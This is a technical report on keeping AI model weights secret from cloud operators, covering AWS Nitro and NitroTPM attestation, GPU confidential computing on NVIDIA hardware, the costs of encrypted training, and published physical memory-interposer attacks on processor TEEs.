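AWS rents out virtual machines, called instances, through its EC2 service. According to AWS (2024), all instances launched since the beginning of 2018 have run on the Nitro System.

Nitro moves storage, networking and server management off the main processors and onto separate cards, each with its own processor and firmware. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes cards for networking, remote disks and drives inside the server. These cards encrypt data as it passes through, and the keys are readable only in the cards' own memory, so software on the main processors can't get them.

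The main card, the Nitro Controller, is the server's root of trust and its only connection to the systems that manage EC2. When the server starts, a chip on the main board holds the processors and any BMC in reset while the Controller checks their firmware. The Controller also measures its own software as it boots. If any of that software has changed, the Controller can't decrypt the data it needs to continue, and AWS takes the server out of service. Otherwise, the Controller loads the hypervisor onto the main board from a read-only drive.

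This hypervisor does little more than divide memory and processors among instances and assign devices to them. It has no networking code, no general-purpose file system and no shell where an administrator could type commands. If code in the hypervisor tries to initiate contact with the Nitro Cards, the cards block the attempt and raise an alarm.

An AWS engineer who needs to repair a server can only send it commands from a fixed set. AWS authenticates and logs each command, and says that none of them gives access to customer data, whatever the engineer's privileges. Because of this restriction, engineers sometimes can't diagnose a subtle fault on the server where it happened, and have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate debugging hardware.

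AWS makes the same promise for AI hardware. In a statement quoted in AWSInsider (2024), it says no employee has a mechanism to access data that customers send to an accelerator or GPU. The promise covers AWS's own Trainium and Inferentia chips and several types of GPU instance. AWS said one of its goals was to isolate AI data, including model weights, from the infrastructure operator.

AWS can also replace the hypervisor while customers' instances keep running, with a barely noticeable effect on their speed. This lets AWS install security fixes without waiting for customers to restart. AWS could use the same method to install a hypervisor that copied memory, since the server would presumably accept any version that AWS had properly signed.

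### What NitroTPM lets a customer verify

Until recently, a customer could lock its own administrators out of an instance but couldn't prove it. In September 2025, AWS introduced a way to verify this, including on instances with GPUs and AI chips (AWS, 2025). It relies on NitroTPM, a virtual TPM that AWS provides to each instance, and on attestable machine images. A machine image is the software package from which an instance starts, and an attestable one comes with a hash of all its contents.

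AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* explains how a customer can combine these with AWS's key management service to control key release:

1. The customer builds the image and gets its reference measurements.
2. The customer writes these measurements into the policy for a decryption key.
3. An instance starts from the image and asks NitroTPM for an attestation document, which contains the instance's measurements and a public key that the customer has supplied.
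4. The instance sends the document to the key service along with its request.
5. If the measurements match the policy, the service encrypts its answer with the public key, so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it.

An AI lab that rents servers from AWS could use this to protect its checkpoints from its own staff. It would build an image with no login and make the decryption key available only to instances running that image. It could also show the evidence to a partner in a joint training project.

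If a policy names one exact image, the customer has to write a new policy for every update. The policy can instead accept any image signed with a particular certificate, but then old images keep passing until the customer replaces the certificate, as AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* warns. As with other boot measurements, a change made to the software after boot shows up only after a restart, according to AWS's *Attestable AMIs*, and only if the change survives the restart.

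For a weights owner worried about AWS, the bigger problem is that the document doesn't identify AWS's own software. Two of its registers would normally record the initial boot code, which AWS controls, but AWS keeps their values constant so that it can update that code without disturbing customers' policies. The descriptions of the other registers don't suggest that any of them measures the hypervisor. The hypervisor also signs the document, so if AWS installed a different one, the customer could receive the same measurements with a valid signature.

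AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* starts from the premise that AWS's staff have no access, then explains how customers can exclude their own staff. AWS therefore doesn't really present NitroTPM as a check on itself.

### What NCC Group reviewed

AWS hired the security firm NCC Group in the last quarter of 2022 to review Nitro's design. NCC Group published the results in May 2023 as *Public Report* (Redford, 2023). The Spanish edition is *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad* (Redford and Kuan, 2023).

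The review examined seven claims, which Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, lists in English. In short, they are:

1. No employee can log in to the host.
2. No administrative command can reach customer content on the host.
3. No employee can access customer content on the server's own drives or on encrypted remote disks.
4. No employee can access encrypted data on the network.
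5. Administrative commands always require authentication and authorisation.
6. AWS always logs their use.
7. Hosts run only tested, signed software from an authorised deployment service, and no employee can put code on them directly.

NCC Group concluded that the design fully supports all seven. It found no back door for emergencies and no alternative route to the hosts. Employees authorized to send administrative commands get short-lived tokens that work only on particular resources, and quotas limit how many machines they can affect in a given period. The reviewers thought a malicious employee could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure.

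Redford and Kuan reached these conclusions by interviewing Nitro's engineers, including the lead engineer, and reading AWS's documents. Some were internal documents that AWS let them read on its own system but not copy. They did no hands-on testing and didn't review in depth how AWS had built any component. They say they can't vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or confirm that the real system matches the design.

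The review also excluded the hypervisor's code, the cards and their firmware, the wider systems that manage EC2, and physical security. These exclusions matter because a flaw in the hypervisor, for example, could let one customer read another's memory even if the administrative commands worked as AWS described. AWS says the review "affirmed" its claims, which is fair for a design review, but a reader could mistakenly think that NCC Group had tried to break into the servers.

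On the seventh claim, the reviewers found that neither someone with administrative access nor a Nitro developer could add unauthorised functions, but a function that AWS had decided to add would be authorised. They also relied partly on incentives, arguing that AWS's employees have no business reason to see customer data and that AWS would suffer if they did. That seems right in normal times, but the report gives no assurance about later technical changes or departures from policy, whether AWS chooses them or is forced into them.

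### What AWS has proved about its hypervisor

AWS has since started to address one of the review's gaps, the correctness of the hypervisor's code, with the Nitro Isolation Engine it announced in December 2025. InfoQ (2026) describes the engine as part of the sixth generation of Nitro, which customers can now rent with AWS's Graviton5 processors.

The Nitro Isolation Engine is a small program that sits beneath the rest of the hypervisor. It controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can use (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*). The rest of the hypervisor still decides when to create a virtual machine and what resources to give it, but it can no longer access customers' memory directly. It must send requests to the engine, which checks each one.

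AWS's engineers used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification. Testing can try only some of the possible inputs, whereas a proof covers all of them. The model and proofs come to about 330,000 lines, and a program called Isabelle/HOL has checked each step. They establish the following properties:

| Property | What the proof establishes |
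|---|---|
| Confidentiality | An observer learns nothing about a virtual machine's private state, apart from permitted disclosures |
| Integrity | Operations on one virtual machine don't change another's private state |
| Functional correctness | Each verified operation does what its specification requires, and always finishes |
| Memory safety | The code never reads or writes outside the memory it should be using |
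| No runtime errors | The code never hits an error that would make it stop unexpectedly |

The confidentiality proof compares two possible states of the server that look the same to an observer but differ in a virtual machine's secrets. After any verified operation, the two states must still look the same. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* gives a simple example of a failure. A program reads a private number and, depending on its value, sets a public number to 1. The observer never sees the private number but can infer something about it from the public one.

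The proofs don't yet cover the whole engine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues report proofs for the operations that create and manage virtual machines, power management, various utility functions, and part of the handling of memory and instruction faults. They have not yet verified the management of PCI devices or of interrupts, the signals devices use to get a processor's attention. This matters for AI training because the weights have to pass through accelerators and NICs, which are normally PCI devices. AWS has put the engine only on servers with Graviton5, a general-purpose processor.

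Saidi notes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that this proof assumes the hardware works correctly and so does the Rust compiler, which turns the source code into a program the processor can run.

The engine makes it harder for an operator to substitute software that reads memory. If someone added a copying tool to the rest of the hypervisor, the engine should refuse its requests. They would have to change the engine too, and the confidentiality proof should then fail, alerting the engineers who maintain the engine. But a server can't check whether its engine has a valid proof. It presumably checks AWS's signature, and AWS could sign an engine whose proof had failed.

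AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, so an outsider could confirm that a particular version of the engine keeps memory private, at least for the operations AWS has verified. A weights owner would also need evidence that the servers it uses were running that version, which NitroTPM's attestation document doesn't appear to provide.

### Approvals at Google and Microsoft

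Google also tries to keep its staff away from production systems, but it relies more on approvals. It identifies administering a production service and changing its software as the two main ways to get access to it.

Google wants employees to do administrative work through automation, through intermediary tools that allow only safe actions, or through emergency access that it audits. It calls this approach Zero Touch Prod, and the controls that remove human access "No Persons", or NoPe. In the system Google describes, changes made through tools are predictable, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. An engineer who wanted to copy a customer's data would have to persuade a colleague to approve it, or use the emergency route and leave a record.

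Google controls software changes with Binary Authorization for Borg, which applies to every service that Borg runs. The system checks that someone has reviewed and approved a program before it can run in production. According to Google, the program must also be built from code in Google's central code repository, through a process that others can verify. Otherwise, an engineer could show reviewers a harmless program and deploy a different one.

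Google keeps emergency access and audits its use, while NCC Group found that the design of AWS's Nitro allows no emergency procedures that bypass its protections. Google's approach is probably better for fixing an unexpected failure quickly, but the audit happens after the access, when model weights may already have been copied.

Microsoft's closest counterpart to Binary Authorization is Azure's build and signing system, together with the code integrity policy that blocks unapproved programs. Microsoft also offers Customer Lockbox, which lets customers approve or reject an engineer's request to see their data during support work. Google's internal approvals don't give customers that choice. But Microsoft needs Customer Lockbox only because its engineers can sometimes reach customer data, and Microsoft also runs the system that enforces the customer's decision.

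### Is this confidential computing?

AWS calls Nitro's protection confidential computing and says it is always on. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, defines the term more narrowly, requiring the computation to take place in a hardware-based TEE that can attest to its state.

AWS's *Confidential computing* defines the term as using specialised hardware and firmware to protect code and data from outside access during processing. One purpose is to protect customers from the cloud operator, which AWS says is the concern it hears about most. AWS says every Nitro instance provides this protection. The other purpose is to let customers divide their own work into more and less trusted parts, or work with partners they don't fully trust. For this, AWS offers Nitro Enclaves, isolated environments that a customer can start from an instance.

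AWS has a reasonable case for calling Nitro confidential computing. Customers mostly want to know that the cloud company's staff can't read their data, and Nitro gives them this without any changes to their code. The protection also extends to accelerators. A definition that required a TEE would exclude Nitro but include products that mainly protect customers from their own staff. TEEs also require customers to trust the processor's maker. In *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, an industry conference presentation, Wilson (2026) says that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust".

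The argument for the Consortium's definition is that customers shouldn't have to trust the party they want protection from. A TEE should protect data even from host software that the operator has written to steal it, and the processor can give the customer evidence to check without relying on the operator. Google uses the term in this sense for its own products. On an ordinary Nitro instance, AWS's hypervisor sets up the isolation, and the customer relies on AWS's assurance that the hypervisor works as described.

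Nitro Enclaves can attest to the software inside them, but AWS says an enclave has only the same protection from the cloud operator as an ordinary instance. Some AWS instances come closer to the Consortium's definition by using AMD's SEV-SNP, a processor feature for confidential virtual machines. AWS says each of these instances has its own memory encryption key.

Both definitions are useful, but the Consortium's better fits the problem of hiding weights from the operator. A customer using AMD's technology in AWS's cloud has to trust AMD's processor, and AWS would need AMD's help, a flaw in the processor or a physical attack to get around its protection. With an ordinary instance on a Graviton server, the customer has to trust AWS for the processor, the cards, the hypervisor and the signatures. A company that mainly fears a rogue administrator could still sensibly prefer Nitro, because it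 protects everything by default.

### Who could still read the weights

An outsider who steals an AWS employee's account gets only that employee's access. That might be enough to stop some instances, but no administrative command returns the contents of the memory that holds the weights. A rogue employee is in much the same position. At Google, where emergency access exists, an employee who used it would probably leave a record, and would probably need someone else's approval for any other action that could expose the data.

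A group of employees could try to change the host software. Suppose a change needs an author and two approvers, and one engineer in a hundred would knowingly help to steal a model. If the company picked the approvers at random, a dishonest author would get two willing ones about once in 10,000 attempts. Real conspirators would approach colleagues they trusted, so their odds would be better. But each approach would risk exposure, and automated tests or engineers outside the group might catch the change.

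These odds don't apply when management makes the decision, because the author and the approvers all work for management. They may not even know the purpose, since a function that copies memory could also be a diagnostic tool. AWS has strong reasons not to do this, because it would have to abandon a design it has promoted for years and risk a great deal of business. But a weights owner who relies on those reasons is trusting AWS's judgement of its own interests.

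AWS says that nobody can access customer data running in EC2, even to fulfil a law enforcement request. That seems plausible for now, because AWS has no tool for complying. It might not remain true if a government could lawfully order AWS to build one. AWS could then install the tool through a live update without interrupting the customer's training run.

AWS has also made its access restrictions contractual, in section 96 of its service terms, according to its *European Digital Sovereignty FAQs*. A customer could therefore have a legal claim if AWS voluntarily broke its promise. But the customer would first have to discover the breach, and NitroTPM's measurements could look the same before and after it.

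## What confidential computing adds, and where it stops in a training cluster

On an ordinary Nitro server, AWS's own hypervisor keeps customers' data private. With confidential computing, the processor does this instead. NVIDIA has extended the protection to GPUs, so weights can stay hidden from the host during training. In NVIDIA's newest systems, the protected area covers a rack of 72 GPUs, but a frontier training run may need more than a thousand such racks.

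### How a confidential virtual machine with a GPU starts

Engineers call the virtual machine the guest and the server beneath it, including the hypervisor, the host. A GPU can't protect a guest's data without help from the main processor. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists two kinds of processor that work, Intel's with TDX and AMD's with SEV. TDX and SEV are features that isolate the guest from the host.

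A guest that will handle secret weights starts roughly as follows:

1. The operator turns on the GPU's confidential mode and resets the GPU so that the mode takes effect.
2. The host creates the guest and assigns the GPU to it. The processor encrypts the guest's memory with a key that the host never receives.
3. The GPU driver inside the guest opens a secure session with the GPU's firmware, using SPDM, and the two agree on encryption keys.
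4. The processor signs a report with a measurement of the guest's software. The GPU signs a report of its own.
5. A verifier that the weights owner trusts checks both reports.
6. If they pass, a key broker sends the guest the key that decrypts the weights.
7. The guest decrypts the weights in its protected memory and sends them to the GPU through the encrypted session.

The host carries the messages for the key agreement in step 3, so the driver and the GPU use a method called Diffie-Hellman to keep the key secret from it. In the simplest version, everyone knows two numbers, g and p. The driver picks a secret number a and sends the remainder of gᵃ after division by p. The GPU picks a secret number b and sends the remainder of gᵇ. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and takes the remainder again, so both get the remainder of gᵃᵇ. The host sees both messages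 but can't feasibly calculate this result from them. It could still try to impersonate the GPU, so the guest also needs a signature that traces back to NVIDIA.

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, programs can run on the GPU only after attestation succeeds, but according to release notes from NVIDIA (2025), the driver waits for a "ready" setting that either the attestation software or the user can switch on. The setting stops a careless user from sending data to an unchecked GPU, but it doesn't prove to an outsider that the GPU passed attestation. Withholding the decryption key protects the weights owner better. As NVIDIA describes it, the model stays encrypted until attestation succeeds and the key then goes into protected memory, so a guest that hasn't passed can't decrypt the weights, whatever its settings.

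### What the host can no longer read

Once the guest is running, the host's software can't read its private memory. The GPU can't read it directly either, so the driver encrypts data and puts it in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies it from there and decrypts it internally. Anyone who controls the host can read the bounce buffer but sees only encrypted data. The encryption also adds a tag that reveals any change, and both sides count their messages so the host can't replay an old one.

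NVIDIA closes several other routes into the GPU. In confidential mode, the BMC can get basic information about the card's health but can't reach customers' data. This mode also disables the JTAG debugging port, and it turns off the GPU's performance counters because they could reveal something about the program. Developers can use a separate mode that leaves the counters on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation.

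Even with confidential computing, model weights must be unencrypted in the GPU's own memory while the GPU uses them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of NVIDIA's H100, explains that the GPU can process code and data only in this form. The GPU restricts access to that memory. The memory is also in the same package as the processor, so tapping the connection between them would require opening the package.

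The host can still disconnect the guest from the network or cut the GPU's power, and NVIDIA doesn't try to prevent this. The host can presumably also see how much encrypted data moves and when.

With confidential computing, if engineers add the operator's memory-copying tool to the host image, the server still passes every fleet check, but the tool copies only encrypted memory. If they put it inside the guest, it could read the weights, but the guest's measurement would change and the broker would withhold the key. This protection works only if the weights owner, or someone it trusts, controls the broker and its policy.

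### How this evidence differs from fleet attestation

Both systems use signed measurements, but the measurements describe different software and go to different parties.

| | Fleet attestation | Confidential guest with a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Security chips that the operator has enrolled or accepted | The processor and GPU, with keys that trace back to Intel or AMD and to NVIDIA |
| Who receives the evidence | The operator's verifier | A verifier that the weights owner chooses |
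| What it measures | The host's firmware and system software, and the firmware of its devices | The guest's software, the processor's protection firmware, and the GPU's firmware and mode |
| What a pass gives | Admission to the fleet | The key to the weights |

A server can go through both host and guest attestation. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a host that attests its hardware before it launches the hypervisor, then creates the guest. They say the user "might (and should)" attest the guest afterwards.

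The guest's evidence covers little of the firmware that a fleet program watches most closely. If a server has an outdated BMC, or boot firmware with the EDK II flaw of October 2026, the guest's reports could look the same as on a healthy server. This is deliberate, since in Gu and colleagues' threat model the guest's data should stay safe even if an attacker controls the boot firmware, the host operating system, the hypervisor and the attached devices.

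Confidential computing might not keep the weights safe if the processor's protection has a flaw. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers on weaknesses in AMD's and Intel's protections, and point out that an attacker who breaks into the guest also defeats the GPU's protection. Many of these attacks start from control of the host. A fleet program makes that control harder for an outsider or a rogue employee to get, so it is a useful second layer of defense against them, though not against the operator.

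### From one GPU to a rack

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100. In the basic mode, each guest gets one GPU, which is enough to run a modest model but far too little to train a frontier one.

Hopper also has a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives one guest all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. This mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not the NVLink traffic between GPUs, so someone able to tap those links could read the weights as the GPUs exchanged them.

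The eight-GPU mode has another weakness, which NVIDIA listed as a known issue in August 2025. It can't replace its encryption keys while the guest is running, so an attacker with high-level access to the server could collect a large amount of data encrypted under the same keys and try to break those keys. The user has to shut down and restart the guest to get new ones, so a training job that runs for weeks would need planned interruptions.

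The Blackwell generation encrypts NVLink as well. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a mode that gives a guest up to eight Blackwell GPUs and encrypts all the links between them. NVIDIA's software did not support this at first. The release notes from the same month limit each guest to one B200 (a Blackwell GPU) and describe the limit as temporary. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid had measured training on eight B200s with NVLink encryption on (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026).

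With the Rubin generation, the security boundary extends to the whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. These racks became generally available on Oracle's cloud in October 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026), but renting one doesn't necessarily mean that confidential mode is on.

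| System | GPUs under one protection boundary | Traffic between processor and GPU | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, basic mode | 1 | Encrypted | None |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Encrypted | Plain |
| Blackwell B200 | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Inside the protected domain | Inside the protected domain |

The larger domain can hold a whole copy of a trillion-parameter model in one rack. Split across eight GPUs, the model's 2 TB of weights come to 250 GB per GPU, more than the 183 GB of usable memory that Asad and Grunseid report for a B200. Split across 72, they come to about 28 GB per GPU, which leaves room for some of the other data that training needs.

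In October 2026, NVIDIA also announced Confidential Bare Metal, a version of its confidential computing that doesn't use virtual machines. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that it lets frontier developers run sensitive work on dedicated servers someone else owns, while managing the software themselves. NVIDIA extended confidential computing to the older Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks at the same time, and Google Cloud extended its support to a server type based on the GB300 version of those racks.

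Bare metal should suit a lab that rents machines from a cloud provider it doesn't trust. NVIDIA says the lab operates and verifies the environment itself, which keeps the provider outside the trusted boundary. But a lab that decides what the machines boot has become the operator, so to keep the weights from its own staff, it would also have to restrict its own control of the software.

Most of the commercial activity so far concerns inference (running a finished model). NVIDIA's product overview mentions inference and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as the times when models need protection. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells a confidential inference service called Model Vault. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can see customers' data in it. Cohere plans to publish the software so that independent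 auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak anything. Model Vault is an example of a company excluding itself from its own machines, but the secrets it protects are customers' prompts and answers, and the model has already finished training.

### Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium

A lot of frontier training doesn't use NVIDIA's GPUs. Anthropic trains and deploys its models on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips as well as on NVIDIA's GPUs, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* by elsiejang1. The article, written after Anthropic's November 2025 cloud partnerships, says TPUs did not yet support confidential computing.

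Google may have added support since, although Google Cloud's recent expansion concerns NVIDIA hardware. A weights owner considering TPUs would first need Google to say whether host software can read a TPU's memory and whether the TPU can sign evidence that someone outside Google can check.

AWS offers Trainium customers the protections of its Nitro System, which are strong against AWS's staff. Unlike NVIDIA's confidential mode, in which the chip maker signs the evidence, Nitro gives the customer no evidence from outside the cloud company. It is less clear whether Trainium itself has any hardware protection against a hostile host.

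The difference between chips matters because labs move models between them. As elsiejang1 argues, weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre they run in. If a lab trained a model in a protected NVIDIA rack and then continued training it on chips without such protection, the operator of those chips could copy it.

### Traffic between racks

24/7 Wall St. reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on a cluster of more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. A cluster of that size would have about 1,400 protected domains of 72 GPUs each. The domains have to exchange data throughout training, and the encryption inside each domain does not cover that traffic.

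What the racks exchange depends on how the engineers divide the work. With fully sharded data parallelism across racks, the weights cross the network layer by layer. If each rack keeps a full copy of the model, the racks may need to exchange only gradients, the adjustments computed from each batch of training data. Gradients also need protection, because someone who had stolen one checkpoint, including the training software's internal state, could apply the later gradients to it and keep the stolen copy up to date.

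Large clusters normally send this data with GPUDirect RDMA. A network card (NIC) in one server reads the data from a GPU's memory and sends it to a NIC in another server, which writes it directly into the memory of a GPU there. The data doesn't pass through the main processors, which saves a lot of time.

NVIDIA's confidential mode doesn't allow GPUDirect RDMA, which gives a NIC direct access to GPU memory. NVIDIA listed it as incompatible in August 2025, and Asad and Grunseid found it blocked on Blackwell in 2026. An ordinary NIC is outside the protected environment, so direct access would expose the contents of GPU memory. The data has to go from the GPU to its guest's memory, across the network to the other guest's memory, and then to the other GPU.

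This detour is slow. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second between the main processor and each protected GPU, because the current software uses only one core to encrypt each GPU's traffic. Sending a 20 GB layer through a 400 Gb/s network card would ideally take 0.4 seconds, but moving it out of the GPU over the encrypted path would take about 2 seconds. The guest would also have to encrypt the data again for the network, and the receiving side would have to reverse these steps. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, likewise expected the main processor's encryption to become the bottleneck once training spread beyond one server.

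An industry standard called TDISP may remove the detour. It lets a guest accept a device such as a GPU or NIC into its protected environment, with encryption on the PCIe link between them. Asad and Grunseid expect that direct transfers could work inside the protected environment if both the GPU and the NIC supported TDISP, but they report that their system did not yet have the hardware and driver support.

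TDISP would also change what a weights owner needs to know about the NIC. An ordinary NIC handles only data that the guest has encrypted, so its firmware doesn't matter much for secrecy. A NIC inside the protected environment might receive unencrypted weights. The weights owner would then need its attestation report, and the NIC would have to encrypt everything it sent with keys the operator couldn't get.

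### Storage and job control

Checkpoints are easier to protect. Gu and colleagues describe how the guest in a confidential virtual machine usually encrypts data in its private memory before sending it to a disk or the network. A training job could do the same with each checkpoint. The operator could then store or delete the file but couldn't decrypt it, as long as the key stayed with the guests and the weights owner.

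Job control is a less obvious risk. Something has to start the job, tell each guest which others to connect to, and replace guests that fail. In an ordinary cluster, the operator's scheduler does this. If the guests accepted every machine the scheduler listed, the operator could add its own guest to the job and get the weights without breaking any encryption. With fully sharded data parallelism, the other guests would send it every layer of the model in a single training step, encrypted with keys it holds.

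The guests therefore have to check one another before they exchange data. They could compare attestation reports directly, or each could prove that it holds a key the broker gives only to guests that have passed attestation. The scheduler could still decide where guests run and when they stop, but the guests would need to refuse other instructions from it, such as to save an unencrypted checkpoint or open a debugging session.

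NVIDIA's confidential containers help with part of this by putting each Kubernetes pod in its own protected environment. Kubernetes is a widely used system for scheduling software across many machines, and a pod is a small group of programs that it runs together. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the first general version list Hopper systems with one GPU, and H100 servers in Protected PCIe mode. The host can't read a pod's memory, but someone still has to design the training job so that its pods reject an impostor.

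| Part of the cluster | What protects it today | What a weights owner has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Memory inside one guest or protected rack | The processors and GPUs | A policy for their reports |
| NVLink inside one server | Encryption on Blackwell, none in Hopper's eight-GPU mode | Physical security, if using Hopper |
| Traffic between guests or racks | Nothing in the GPU's confidential mode | Encryption by the guests |
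| Direct transfers between GPUs and NICs | Confidential mode blocks them | TDISP support in both devices, and encryption by the NIC |
| Checkpoints | The operator's own storage encryption | Encryption by the guest before it writes the file |
| Job control | Isolation of each guest or pod | Checks between guests, and limits on the scheduler's commands |

Most of these additions use familiar technology, but combining them at full speed is a separate problem. NVIDIA's account of Vera Rubin covers the links inside a rack. Asad and Grunseid measured a single server, as did Lee and colleagues. None of these sources demonstrates a training run that stays confidential across hundreds of racks, including its storage and job control.

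### What inference costs

Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai made the best recent measurements. They ran the same work with confidential computing on and off, using one server with two Intel processors and eight B200s. The company's name suggests that it has an interest in reporting low overhead, though the results include some unflattering figures.

They found that confidential computing slowed inference by about 1–3% when the software was well configured. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and about 3% on eight, with 1,024 input tokens and 2,048 output tokens per request. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* similarly reports performance at 98% of the unprotected level.

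Poor configuration can make the loss much larger. With standard software, a smaller model on one GPU ran 34–39% slower. The software normally copies each new token back to the main processor while the GPU starts on the next one, but in confidential mode the GPU had to wait for each copy to finish. Moving the copying to a separate thread brought the loss below 1% in a test on a larger model.

The loss was also larger for short answers. On eight GPUs, it was about 14% when the model produced only 256 tokens per request. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process the input, and the resulting delay takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

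### What training costs

Training on the same server cost more than well-configured inference, because the GPUs exchange large amounts of data in every step:

| Model | Time with protection | Time without | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 15.8 s | 13.95 s | 13% |
| The same model, with some 8-bit numbers | 18.0 s | 14.5 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, divided into experts | 2.40 s | 2.16 s | 11% |

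Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole increase to encrypting communication between GPUs. The calculations ran at practically the same speed. NVLink encryption reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by about 10–18%, depending on the kind of transfer, and small messages took about four times as long to arrive.

An increase of 11–13% would add eight or nine days to A.X K1's 73 days of pre-training. Many owners of model weights would probably accept that. But that run used many servers, and the slow path between them would add a further delay that a test on one server can't measure.

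In an earlier study, Lee and colleagues found much larger slowdowns in data-parallel training, in which every GPU has a full copy of the model and the GPUs combine their gradients after processing different data. On four GPUs, protection made each training step take 8.68 times as long on average. For GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019, it took 41.6 times as long.

Much of this came from the number of separate encrypted messages. The GPUs combine gradients by passing pieces around a ring. With n GPUs, each piece of work takes 2(n − 1) rounds, and in every round each GPU encrypts one message and decrypts another. If a training step needs k such exchanges, each GPU performs this many cryptographic operations:

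4k(n − 1)

GPT-2-XL needed 142 exchanges per step, or 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations on four GPUs. The image-recognition model ResNet-50 needed five exchanges, or 60 operations, and slowed down far less.

Lee and colleagues reduced the encryption overhead by sending fewer, larger messages. They increased each exchange from 44 MB to about 430 MB, which cut the number of exchanges from 145 to 9. Encrypting each exchange added 1.6 times as much overhead, but the total fell by about 90%. GPT-2-XL still took 3.03 times as long as it did without protection.

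These figures are a poor guide to current hardware. NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for this kind of multi-GPU training, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs to imitate it. When they checked the programs against a real H100, the results were within 16% of the H100's for image models and differed by about 1.3% on average for language models. The check used only one GPU, so it couldn't test encryption between GPUs. Hopper's eight-GPU mode avoided that encryption overhead by leaving NVLink unencrypted, and Blackwell presumably encrypts the links with dedicated hardware.

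The slowdown also depended on the workload. GPT-2-XL left so little spare memory that each GPU could process only one training example at a time, so the GPUs did little computation between exchanges. When Lee and colleagues tried fully sharded data parallelism on two GPUs, which needed fewer exchanges, training took only 21% longer. Their finding about message sizes will probably apply for longer than the 41.6-fold slowdown, particularly to traffic between servers, where guests still have to encrypt in software.

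### What independent researchers could establish

An owner of model weights who relies on NVIDIA's confidential mode has to trust a design that outsiders can only partly inspect. Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection works and measured its overhead. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and the Ohio State University, tried to work out how it operates.

NVIDIA has published high-level descriptions and the source code of some drivers, but the GPU's firmware is closed, so the researchers had limited material. They added monitoring code to the open drivers, intercepted calls in the closed ones, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents.

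This let them reconstruct much of the design. A small processor inside the GPU negotiates a master secret with the driver, and separate keys for different kinds of traffic come from that secret. Another small processor appears to set up the protected region of GPU memory and sign the attestation report. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture, and according to the researchers only that processor can use it.

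A talk at an NVIDIA conference and NVIDIA's patents name different processors as the one that handles attestation, and Gu and colleagues couldn't tell from outside which was right. They argue that the answer makes no difference to security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. Still, their uncertainty shows how little an outsider can confirm about the component that signs the evidence.

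They also tested whether data stayed protected on the various paths between the guest and the GPU, and reported their security findings to NVIDIA. They used a single H100 throughout because their system didn't support confidential computing with several GPUs. Their discussion of the multi-GPU features, which training a large model depends on, was therefore only conceptual.

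## What physical possession of the hardware lets an operator do

Confidential computing is meant to stop the operator's software from reading a guest's memory, but the operator also owns the server and can have someone physically open it.

An outside attacker would have to get into and out of the building unnoticed by guards and cameras, but the operator employs the guards. It also buys the boards, decides which repairs a server needs, and can move a machine to a workshop for a month without telling any customer why. Its engineers can practise on identical machines before working on the target.

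### Three attacks on server memory

In September and October 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks on TEEs. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. Teams from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, described in SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and then TEE.fail. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. All three work against SGX, Intel's older kind of TEE, which protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine.

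| Attack | Protection it defeats | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What the researchers got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The machine's attestation key, within 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from a program in an AMD confidential virtual machine |

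TEE.fail works on DDR5, the newer type of memory, so it affects more recent servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. The AMD processors in the study were Zen 5.

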